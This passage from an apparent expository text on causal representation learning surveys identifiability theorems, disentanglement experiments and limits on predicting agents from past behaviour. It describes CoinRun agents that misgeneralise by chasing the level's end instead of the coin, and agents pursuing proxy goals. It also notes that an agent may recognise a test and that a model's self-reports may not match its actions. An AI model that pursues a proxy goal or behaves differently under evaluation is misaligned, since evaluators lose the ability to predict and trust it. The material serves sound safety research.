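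Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence is no longer enough to identify the hidden causes when the mixing is nonlinear. Any two continuous measurements, even strongly correlated ones, can be turned into two independent, uniform variables by replacing one with its percentile and the other with its percentile among cases with the same value of the first. This works whatever process produced the measurements, and starting with the other measurement usually gives a different independent pair. Finding independent factors is therefore no evidence that they are the real causes.

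### The disentanglement experiment

A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates depends on only one factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that we cannot determine from unlabelled data alone whether a representation is disentangled. Any two or more independent factors with a density can be reversibly recoded in infinitely many ways that leave their distribution unchanged but make each new coordinate depend on all the original factors almost everywhere.

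One way to build such a recoding for uniform factors is to replace each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotate by 45 degrees, and convert the results back to percentiles. If the first factor stays at 0.9 and the second rises from 0.5 to 0.9, both new coordinates change, from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.50, 0.97).

The theorem covers independent factors, the special case of the causal problem in which no factor causes another. The problem is harder when factors can cause one another. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that learning causal variables and their relations from pixels is impossible with observational data alone.

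Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result leaves open whether practical methods have biases that happen to suit real images. Locatello and colleagues tested six of the leading methods. All six train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (ten here) and tries to reconstruct the image from them. Each method changes the training objective in a different way to encourage separate factors. The researchers ran each method at six strengths of this change, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets of simple images with known factors, for a total of 12,600 models.

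On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, and a bad setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. In one test, they chose the settings that had scored best on one dataset and compared them with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed but the same dataset and measure of disentanglement, the chosen settings matched or beat the random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, hardly better than chance, when the measure changed too. A larger version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), trained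 over 14,000 models on eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

The experiment used toy images and one family of methods, so the percentages may not apply to other networks. It is still good evidence that knowing the data, the method and the settings is not enough to predict whether a network will separate the factors.

### What makes the factors identifiable

A second source of data can reveal the rotation. Suppose the stain varies more at another hospital, where z₂ has variance 4 and z₁ still has variance 1. The covariance of w₁ and w₂ is half the difference between these variances, (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so w₁ and w₂ are correlated there, although the true factors are independent at both hospitals. If we assume that the factors are independent everywhere and that the mixing is linear and the same everywhere, data from both hospitals identify the factors up to order, sign and scale.

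However, the two factors' variances must change by different amounts at the second hospital. If both had risen to 4, the cloud would still be round and the rotation would still be undetectable.

The hospital's name is an auxiliary variable here, which is extra information recorded with each image that we can use to tell when the distribution of the factors has changed. Hyvärinen and colleagues later proved similar results for nonlinear mixing, assuming that the factors are independent of one another given the auxiliary variable and that their distributions change enough with it.

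Interventions can also make it possible to recover hidden factors that affect one another. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises several such theorems. A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its usual causes. In 2023 Chandler Squires and colleagues showed that, if the mixing and the causal relations are both linear, one perfect intervention on each factor is enough to identify everything, and in the worst case is also necessary. Brehmer and colleagues instead use pairs of observations from before and after a random intervention, without needing to know which factor it changed. They tested this on simple images, including simulated scenes of a robot arm.

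Schölkopf and colleagues propose a more general assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal mechanisms. If only the stain changes, z₂ changes alone while w₁ and w₂ both change, so a learner that selects the variables with the fewest changes will choose the z's. But this rule can also select the wrong variables. If a new hospital has both denser tissue and darker stain, by equal amounts, both z's change but only w₂ does, so the learner would choose the w's. In medicine, several factors often change at once, as in Castro and colleagues' example of a clinic with older patients and weaker scanners.

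Schölkopf and colleagues note that the variables a learner can extract, and their level of detail, depend on the shifts and interventions in its data. If a scanner mark has appeared on every tumour image and no others, the learner has no basis for treating the mark and the tumour as separate factors.

### One theorem and its assumptions

Most of the earlier theorems require interventions that are hard to arrange or to recognise. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows each environment to change any number of factors, in ways the learner doesn't know, and the changes may weaken causal influences without removing them. The mixing can also be nonlinear. The theorem takes the number of factors as given and makes the following assumptions.

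| Assumption | Could anyone check it for images or text? |
|---|---|
| The same smooth, reversible function turns the factors into the observation in every environment, without adding noise | It is false for text, which is discrete. For images, it fails when one object hides another. |
| The factors have the same causal graph in every environment, with no cycles | Only by using outside knowledge of the subject |
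| Each factor is a smooth function of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise | A bad fit to the data would count against it, but a good fit would not confirm it. |
| Every combination of factor values can occur in every environment, with a smooth density | It is false for yes-or-no factors, such as whether a tumour is present. |
| Faithfulness: the factors have no statistical independences beyond those the graph implies | Not without already knowing the factors |
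| The distribution of the factors changes in enough different ways between environments | Anyone can count the environments, but judging the variety of the changes requires knowing the factors. |
| The learner matches the exact distribution in each environment and finds the solution with the fewest links | No. Real datasets are finite, and training may not find the best solution. |

If all this holds, the learner recovers the entire causal graph, apart from the names of the factors. For each factor, it recovers an unknown function of that factor and its "surrounding parents". These are the factor's direct causes that also directly cause everything the factor directly affects.

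For example, suppose age affects the severity of a disease, severity affects the darkness of a shadow on an X-ray, and there are no other direct effects among the three. The learner recovers age and severity separately, each on an unknown scale. Because the shadow affects neither of the others, severity counts as its surrounding parent, and the factor recovered for the shadow may mix shadow and severity. Someone would still have to work out which recovered factor is age.

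Ng and colleagues simulated three factors in a chain like this one, and another three in which two affect the third. Their method found the right graph both times. They leave tests on real data to future work.

Even if we accept everything else, the number of environments required is a serious obstacle. The theorem needs at least 14 for a chain of three factors and at least 56 for a chain of ten. If each of the ten factors affects all the later ones, it needs more than 270. By comparison, the lymph-node network had only three training hospitals. An earlier theorem by Kun Zhang and colleagues needs only nine environments for the chain of three, but it recovers which factors are linked, not the direction of the links.

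### Fewer environments and finite data

If the mixing is linear, the number of environments needed can grow with the logarithm of the number of factors, as Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability*. With interventions on one factor at a time, it has to grow in proportion to the number of factors.

Intervening on several factors at once reduces the number of environments needed. For any two factors, there must be an environment that intervenes on the first and not the second, and another that does the reverse. With four environments, we could assign each factor a different pair, which is enough for six factors. With ten environments, we could assign each factor a different set of five, which is enough for 252 factors. Intervening on one factor at a time would take 252 environments. The method also needs data without interventions.

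The learner doesn't have to know in advance which factors each environment changed. The theorem shows that the learner can recover this, along with the causal graph and each factor up to order and scale, with no mixing between a factor and its parents.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each measurement must be a weighted sum of the factors, the causal relations must be linear, and an intervention must hold its targets constant. There must also be two noise settings, and no two factors can have the same ratio of noise variance between the two settings. The second hospital in the rotation example was informative because it met this requirement.

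Lee and colleagues also prove error bounds for finite samples. They know of only one previous paper with such bounds for causal representation learning. In that paper, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

They suggest gene-editing experiments that alter several genes at once as an application, where the interventions, at least, are realistic. The linear assumption is clearly false for photographs, because moving an object two centimetres does not change the pixels by twice as much as moving it one centimetre. One of the two theorems allows realistic mixing but requires many environments and unlimited data, while the other covers few environments and limited data but assumes unrealistic mixing.

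### Predicting beyond the observed range

Knowing the factors is not enough to predict the outcome when they take new values. If the outcome follows a sine curve over the observed range of a factor, we can measure that factor perfectly and still not know whether the curve continues as a sine or a polynomial.

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, give conditions under which this kind of extrapolation is possible. Let A be an action, such as the dose of a drug, that affects hidden factors Z. We observe X, which might be an image of some cells, and an outcome Y:

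$$Z = MA + V, \qquad X = g(Z), \qquad Y = \ell(Z) + U$$

V and U are noise, M is an unknown matrix, and ℓ can be any smooth function. The task is to predict the average outcome of setting the action to a value a\* outside the range tried so far. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that a regression of the outcome on the action cannot do this in general, because two systems can have the same average outcome at every action value tried but different averages at higher values.

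The noise V provides a way round the problem. Even at ordinary doses, it sometimes pushes the factors to values that would be typical of a much higher dose. With enough data, we can therefore learn ℓ over the whole range of the factors. The average outcome at the new dose is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(A = a^*)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Ma^* + V)],$$

where "do" means that somebody sets the action instead of merely observing it. The method has four steps:

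1. Train an autoencoder on X, with a penalty that makes the average representation change linearly with the action.
2. Regress the representation on the action. What the regression leaves unexplained is an estimate of V.
3. Fit the outcome as a function of the representation plus a function of this estimate. The second function allows for hidden causes that affect both Z and Y.
4. Calculate the representation that the new action would give on average, add the estimated noise from each observed case, and average the predicted outcomes.

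The representation matches the true factors only up to an affine transformation, meaning a rotation, stretch or shear combined with a constant displacement. The 45-degree rotation therefore remains undetected, but it does no harm here because the rotated factors still change linearly with the dose and the outcome is still a function of them.

This counts against the strong claim, because the forecaster doesn't need to know which coordinate of the representation affects the outcome, and the coordinates don't even need to correspond to separate causes. But the forecast still depends on the causal assumptions that the action affects the outcome only through Z and that nothing that affects the outcome also influences the choice of action.

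In simulations with 10,000 observations, the researchers varied each action between −1 and 1 in training and between −3 and −1 in testing. With two, four and ten factors, the method had a much smaller error than a network that predicted the outcome directly from the actions. The method did about as well as a version given the true factors. In a test with a single factor, extrapolation was almost perfect when the training actions ranged from −1.2 to 1.2, but worse with a narrower range.

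An example shows why the range matters. Let Z = A + V, with V standard normal and A spread evenly between −1 and 1. Of 10,000 cases, about 42 will have Z above 3, and probably none will have Z above 5. If somebody sets A to 3, half of all cases will have Z above 3 and 2.3% will have Z above 5. The theorem requires only that such large values of Z be possible, but an actual forecast depends on how many of them the data contain.

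The assumption that the action has a linear effect is also hard to defend outside the observed range. Suppose a drug's effect on the cells is proportional to the dose up to 1 and then levels off. Data from doses below 1 would fit the linear assumption, but the forecast for a dose of 3 would be wrong. The method needs an assumption about the shape of the curve from action to factors, even though it needs none for the curve from factors to outcome. The assumption about the action is easier to defend when somebody understands how the action works.

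### Features of networks trained for another purpose

Schölkopf and colleagues point out that deep learning preserves the statistical properties of data well but does not capture what would happen under interventions. According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), a causal representation must also ensure that changing one learned factor corresponds to changing one factor in the world, with the right effects on the others. A representation can be accurate, compact and made up of statistically independent parts without meeting this condition.

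We can infer little from the identifiability theorems about the features of an ordinary classifier or language model. The theorems apply to models that reproduce the whole distribution of the observations, under a stated causal structure, and they usually require data from different environments to be kept separate. A tumour classifier can discard anything that does not help it predict the label, and its developers usually pool the data.

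The impossibility theorem concerns learners without labels, so it doesn't show that such networks fail to find real causes, either. Labels can help. If the tumour label depends on cell density and not on the stain, it provides information for distinguishing z₁ from z₂ that the images alone do not. But if the training hospitals with more tumours also use darker stain, training on the label favours a mixture of the two.

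Finding a factor in a network's activations also does not show that any single activation represents it. Researchers often look for factors with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. Suppose a network represents tissue by two activations, w₁ and w₂. A probe can recover cell density exactly, as (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and stain darkness as (w₂ − w₁)/√2, even though each activation mixes the two factors. If a researcher raises w₁ by 1 to see what it does, the rest of the network receives the representation of a tissue with cells 0.71 standard deviations denser and a stain 0.71 standard deviations lighter.

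Researchers can observe and change every activation in a trained network, unlike the hidden factors of the world. They can therefore establish that an activation is a cause of the output without any of these theorems, although several explanations may still fit the same network. But an experiment on the network cannot show that the activation will correspond to the same property of the tissue at a hospital with a different stain.

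## Predicting an agent's decisions from its past behaviour

Evaluators often have only a record of what a system has done, without access to its activations. They can still test a classifier on new inputs, but it is harder to test an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, because its actions change the situation and some situations are too dangerous to stage. People predict each other in such cases by working out what someone wants and believes, and then what they would do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how well this method can predict AI systems. They find that an observer can sometimes rule out a decision, but that in many new situations even an ideal observer can't rule out any.

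### An ideal agent and an ideal observer

The observer starts with four generous assumptions:

1. The agent's choices follow from a structural causal model of its surroundings, which is its world model. Nothing inside the system has to look like this model, as long as the model reproduces what the system does.
2. The agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility under its world model. Utility is a number between 0 and 1, such as a training reward.
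3. The world model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent grounded.
4. The observer also knows these probabilities and can measure the utility. This takes unlimited data in which the agent sometimes makes each of the available decisions.

The agent then moves to a new environment. It has some information about what has changed, applies the change to its world model, and takes the decision that now has the highest expected utility.

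The observer knows only that the agent's world model fits everything the agent did in training. For any two decisions, the preference gap is the expected utility of one minus that of the other, according to the agent's world model in the new environment. If the gap is positive in every world model that fits that behaviour, the agent will not take the decision with the lower utility. An agent is weakly predictable in a situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the observer can rule out every dangerous decision.

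### Two treatments and a new drug

In the main example, an AI agent chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients with a disease. Their blood pressure, Z, is also either 0 or 1. The patients belong to five equally common types, but neither the agent nor the observer can see which type a patient is. The agent is then asked to treat patients who all take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1.

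The table shows two world models, A and B, that the agent might have. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1. An outcome of 1 means the treatment works.

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training (A and B) | Outcomes with the drug (A) | Outcomes with the drug (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
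| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rates | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

The models agree on everything that happens in training, where treatment 1 is better. With the drug, treatment 1 is best in model A and treatment 0 is best in model B. No amount of training data can tell the observer which of them the agent has. (An agent that didn't know about the drug would simply go on choosing treatment 1. The difficulty arises because this agent adapts.)

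We can also work out how large the preference gap could be. Types 1 and 4 already have a blood pressure of 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both types, which are 40% of patients, and treatment 0 works for only one of them, which is 20%. The other 60% of patients never had a blood pressure of 1 in training, so a world model can give them any outcomes at all. With the drug, the success rate of treatment 1 is therefore between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest possible gaps are

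$$\min \Delta_{1 > 0} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \min \Delta_{0 > 1} = 0.2 - 1 = -0.8,$$

where Δ₁>₀ is the utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0, and Δ₀>₁ is the reverse. To rule out treatment 0, the observer would need the first number to be above zero, and to rule out treatment 1, the second. Neither is. The data are still worth something, because without them both minimums would be −1.

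### When the observer can rule out a decision

Theorem 1 generalises this reasoning to any shift that sets some variables to known values. For each decision, the observer takes the cases in which those variables already had the new values. The worst case for the decision is that it fails in all the other cases, and the best case is that it succeeds in all of them. The observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best case is worse than some other decision's worst case. If the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that fit the data and disagree about which decision is better, so no cleverer analysis of the same data would help. (If the agent sees further information before it decides, the formula also has to allow for how the shift changes the frequency of that information.)

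The condition is demanding. Suppose the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, a share p of patients had a blood pressure of 1 in training, and the two treatments worked for shares s₁ and s₀ of those patients. Treatment 0 can be ruled out only if

$$s_1 - s_0 > \frac{1 - p}{p}.$$

With p = 0.4, as in the example, the right-hand side is 1.5, so no result would have let the observer rule out either treatment. At p = 0.9, a difference of just over 11 percentage points is enough to rule one out, and at p = 0.99, just over one point is enough. An observer can therefore predict the agent only when the new situation was already common in training.

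This forecast bears on the strong claim about causal features, because the observer can make it without knowing whether blood pressure affects the outcome. The bounds allow for both possibilities. But the forecast still requires causal assumptions, namely that the agent knows what its own decisions cause, and that both agent and observer know that the drug sets blood pressure directly.

### When only the shifted variables are known

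The second drug has a known effect, but more often people know that something will be different at a new hospital without knowing how. Theorem 3 covers this case. If a grounded agent learns that the mechanisms behind one or more variables have changed, but not how, then the agent is not weakly predictable in any context, and so not strongly predictable either. The preference gap between any two decisions can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the agent did in training. The published proof is for binary variables.

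The medical example shows why. The agent might interpret the unknown change as one that gives every patient the opposite blood pressure from the one they had in training. Each patient was observed only at their original level, so a world model can assign any outcome at the other one. In one model that fits the data, treatment 1 then works for everybody and treatment 0 for nobody, and in another the reverse is true. The drug limited the gap because it left 40% of patients as they were, but this change could affect every patient.

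The observer in this theorem knows exactly which variables will change, but that is not enough to predict the agent's decision. A causal assumption would help: if blood pressure has no effect on the outcome in the agent's world model, and the agent doesn't see it before choosing, the success rates stay at 40% and 60% however blood pressure changes, and the agent will choose treatment 1. An assumption about the size of the effect would also be enough, because treatment 1 is still better if each success rate in the agent's model changes by less than ten percentage points.

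### How the bounds move

In practice an observer may know a little more than Theorem 3 assumes, or a little less than Theorem 1 requires. Bellot and colleagues work through several such cases with the same two treatments.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug sets blood pressure to 1, and the agent is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
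| Blood pressure is 1 in 90% of new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.56 | −1 |
| The drug sets blood pressure to 1, and the agent is roughly grounded | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The drug sets blood pressure to 1, and the agent pursues a proxy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure changes in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The second row is about an older group of patients. Demographic data show how common each blood pressure level is among them, and the agent receives the same data. Theorem 4 gives a bound for such cases, and the row applies it to a patient whose blood pressure is 1. The bound isn't always the tightest possible. In this example, a gap of −1 would require treatment 1 to succeed in more than 100% of cases. If we cap the success rate at 100%, the lowest gap is −0.89. With or without the cap, data about the new patients make the agent's decisions somewhat more predictable than they are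 under Theorem 3, even without any new outcomes.

In the third row, the agent's probabilities in training can differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues found the two figures by sampling many distributions within that distance, so the true minimums may be lower. In this case we can calculate the minimums directly. Each observed probability in the bound can fall by up to 0.1 but not below zero, which gives −0.6 and −0.9.

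The fourth row concerns an agent that has learned to pursue something other than the utility the observer measures. For example, it may have its own measure of a patient's progress, which usually agrees with the official one. The observer assumes that when a treatment works by the official measure, it also works by the agent's measure at least 90% of the time. This has to hold in training, for both treatments and both levels of blood pressure, but the observer doesn't have to assume anything about how the measures are related after the shift. If the 90% is replaced by zero, both bounds fall to −1. An observer who knows nothing about what the agent is pursuing can't predict anything from its behaviour, even if the agent's world model is perfect.

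An agent might also be indifferent to small differences in utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the difference in utility exceeds some margin, which makes the condition in Theorem 1 harder to meet.

Other information can tighten the bounds, such as the agent's behaviour in further environments, particularly ones where somebody has already made part of the change. Suppose a shift will set two independent variables, each of which has its new value in 70% of training cases. Both have their new values in only 49% of cases, which is too few to rule out any decision by the formula above. If the observer also has data from an environment where one variable was already set, both have their new values in 70% of cases there, and a difference in success rates of more than 43 percentage points is enough to rule out a decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that such data never make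 the bounds worse.

Another source is a causal diagram, or part of one. In the medical example, prediction is difficult because hidden types influence both blood pressure and the outcome. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds become tighter if, among patients with the same value of some other measured variable, nothing hidden influences both. The simplest version of this assumption is that nothing hidden influences both among patients as a whole. We can then use the patients whose blood pressure was already 1 to predict what would happen if everybody's were 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the gap is +0.5 and the agent will choose treatment 1. This assumption excludes both model A and model B. However, the assumption has to be true of the agent's world model, so a correct diagram of the disease would help only if the agent's model has the same structure.

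### Judgements of harm and fairness

The same method can show what the agent's world model implies about harm. Treatment 1 harms a patient if treatment 0 would have worked and treatment 1 doesn't. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. According to the agent's model, the share of patients harmed could be anything from zero to 40%. It is zero if treatment 1 works for everyone whom treatment 0 would have helped, and 40% if the two treatments help entirely different people.

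Behaviour reveals even less about one standard measure of fairness, which is how much a person's expected outcome would have changed if they had belonged to another group. Any behaviour is consistent with a world model in which changing the person's group would make no difference, and also with models in which it would guarantee a good outcome or guarantee a bad one. An auditor who has only a record of decisions therefore can't establish whether those decisions are fair by this measure under the agent's own model.

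### CoinRun

The medical agent is hypothetical, but researchers have trained agents whose behaviour fits two different goals. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fatal obstacles to a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin brings the only reward. A level ends when the player collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels and can always make new ones.

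Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end, so an agent that wanted the coin would do the same as one that wanted to reach the end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

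A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a similar experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin's position was random, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that this small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. An agent heading for the end of a level will often pick up a coin on its way, so the success rate alone is poor evidence about its goal, and its behaviour in levels where the goals conflict is much better evidence.

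Theorem 1 explains why the training record alone could not show how the agent would behave in the new situation. The coin was always in the same place during training, so no training case resembled the new situation. The reward and the proxy also coincided on every training level the agent completed, just as the tumour coincided with the scanner mark.

Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became less common as they trained agents on a higher proportion of levels with the coin in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level at test time. Training on such levels separates the goal of getting the coin from the goal of running to the end, but it doesn't logically rule out a mixed goal, such as "get the coin if it is near the end, and otherwise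 run to the end". The agents' inductive bias must explain why they learned the more general goal, as it does for the networks that continued a curve in one way and not another.

Someone who knew the 2021 result could also have correctly predicted what the agents in the two later papers would do after standard training, before anyone had trained them. This is a forecast of type (d), about networks that do not exist yet. It assumes only that similar training on the same game will give a similar result, and the forecaster doesn't need to know why the agents learned to run to the end. It would be less reliable for a different game or training method.

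### Do capable agents have world models?

Bellot and colleagues assume that a world model guides the agent, and they cite two kinds of support, one of which comes from decision theory. A theorem by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont shows that a causal model can describe an agent's preferences if they satisfy certain axioms of rationality. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) say in *General agents contain world models* that most current AI systems violate such axioms, and that such theorems may assign a model even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

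Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that can adapt well to a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts in a decision task must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its architecture or training.

This theorem is close to what Bellot and colleagues need, but it is of limited help to a forecaster. To apply it, the forecaster must already know that the agent copes well with many shifts, but forecasters are usually trying to find out how the agent copes with shifts.

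The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues requires the agent to be good at many goals, but only in one environment. These goals include sequences such as "reach this state, then take that action". The environment has finitely many states, which the agent fully observes, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic, and for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

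The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. We offer the agent two ways to succeed: press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in the next 50 pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. When k is small, blue is the better choice, and when k is large, red is. A perfect agent switches from blue to red at a k of about 15, and from this we can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time. The same method works for every transition in the environment. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

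$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Longer goals give a better estimate, even if the agent often fails at them.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals one step ahead without any information about the probabilities, so nobody can extract that information from it. The method can still work when the theorem's assumptions fail. The researchers tested it on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the error, but the average error still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

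*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments the agent can see only in part. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

### Certifying part of a world model

Probably no real agent is good at every goal of a given length. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that failure at some long goals is unavoidable for any imperfect agent whose policy contains no randomness and depends only on the current state and the goal. However low we set the standard of success, the agent falls below it on some sufficiently long goal. An agent can also be very successful while its model of some irrelevant part of the environment is completely wrong.

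They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, with δ below one half, then the error in the estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

This is about 0.03 for the door, with the same numbers as before. So a fairly accurate certificate for one part of the world model is possible without any assumption about the rest, but the guarantee covers only that part. The certification algorithm also takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so the tester must already know how a particular door behaves to confirm that the agent knows it.

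### Whether the theorems justify the starting assumption

These results give some support to the grounding assumption. If an agent achieves many long goals in its training environment, its policy contains accurate information about what its actions do there. Certification can show this for the actions that matter.

The theorems don't justify the rest. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The theorem also doesn't determine which causal model the agent has, because the transition probabilities usually don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Models A and B also match on everything that happens in training, so a method that recovers only what happens in training can't distinguish them. The theorems apply even less to the CoinRun agents, because those agents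 learned one task and nobody could give them another goal.

When Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can rule out a decision, the conclusion relies on the agent being rational and grounded, and it could be wrong about a system that is neither. Their negative results hold without those assumptions. If an observer who makes them still can't rule out a decision, an observer who assumes less can't either, because dropping an assumption only adds to the models that fit.

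A better objection to the negative results is that they count every model that fits the data, however unlikely. Model B, in which a change in blood pressure reverses the ranking of the treatments, may be much less likely than a model in which the ranking stays the same. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not probabilistic, and contrast them with work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that gives each theory a probability based on the data. An observer with good reasons to think that certain world models are more likely could say that the agent will probably choose treatment 1. But the agent's behaviour in training could not provide those reasons, since models A and B fit it equally well. Relying on simplicity would also raise the same difficulties as it did with the sine and the polynomial.

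The theorems limit only an observer whose sole evidence is the agent's past behaviour. One could instead test the agent in a realistic copy of the new environment, although it might recognise the test. One could also ask a language model what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues warn that its answer may not match its later actions. The remaining option is to examine the network itself. Two networks can give the same answers throughout training but compute them differently, and someone with access to the weights can look for that difference before the new situation arises.

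## Parenthesis-checking networks

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for differences of this kind in hundreds of small networks. All the networks gave almost the same answers on inputs like those in training. Li and colleagues asked whether they could predict what each network would do with inputs of another kind from the way it processed the training-like inputs.

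### Counting and nesting

The networks read a string of parentheses and answer "true" or "false". Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule is that a string is true if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The nesting rule is that each opening parenthesis must also pair with a later closing one. This can be checked with a running total that, from left to right, rises by 1 at each opening parenthesis and falls by 1 at each closing one. The string is properly nested if the total ends at zero and never falls below it.

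| String | Running total | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Does training include this kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | true | true | Yes |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | Yes |
| `))(((())` | −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | false | No |

The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 parentheses. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The OOD test set had 1,000 strings like the last one in the table, with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. The task is useful because researchers can forecast how the networks will classify these strings, then run the networks to check the forecast.

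Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads (explained below) per layer. Each was trained with one of three strengths, including zero, of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 were right on at least 99% of new strings of the kind they were trained on.

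### What the networks learned

A network's OOD score is the percentage of the 1,000 test strings that it labels false, which is the correct label for all of them under the nesting rule. A network that only counts parentheses scores 0%, and one that always applies the nesting rule scores 100%. Of the 270 networks, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, but only three of those 28 scored 100%.

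None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, most two-layer networks leaned towards it, and three-layer networks varied the most. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in networks with two. Because the rule that training favoured depended on the network's depth, it is hard to forecast the outcome by asking which rule is simpler.

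Another 18 networks followed neither rule on the test strings. They called a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise. About 55% of the test strings begin with a closing parenthesis, so these networks scored about 55%. They can't have used this rule on strings like those in training, because it is right on only 75% of them. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early in training, and that these networks learned to override it only on the kinds of strings they were trained on. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have used the first-symbol rule earlier in training, which supports this explanation. The leftover rule did not show up in accuracy on familiar strings.

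Even with every setting fixed, changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the data could move a network's OOD score by more than 90 percentage points.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These networks may behave very differently on other data. With the coloured digits, colour was the better guide in training, so every ordinary run would tend to produce a network that makes the same mistake. Here, counting and nesting are equally accurate on the training strings, so small details of the training run can determine which one a network learns.

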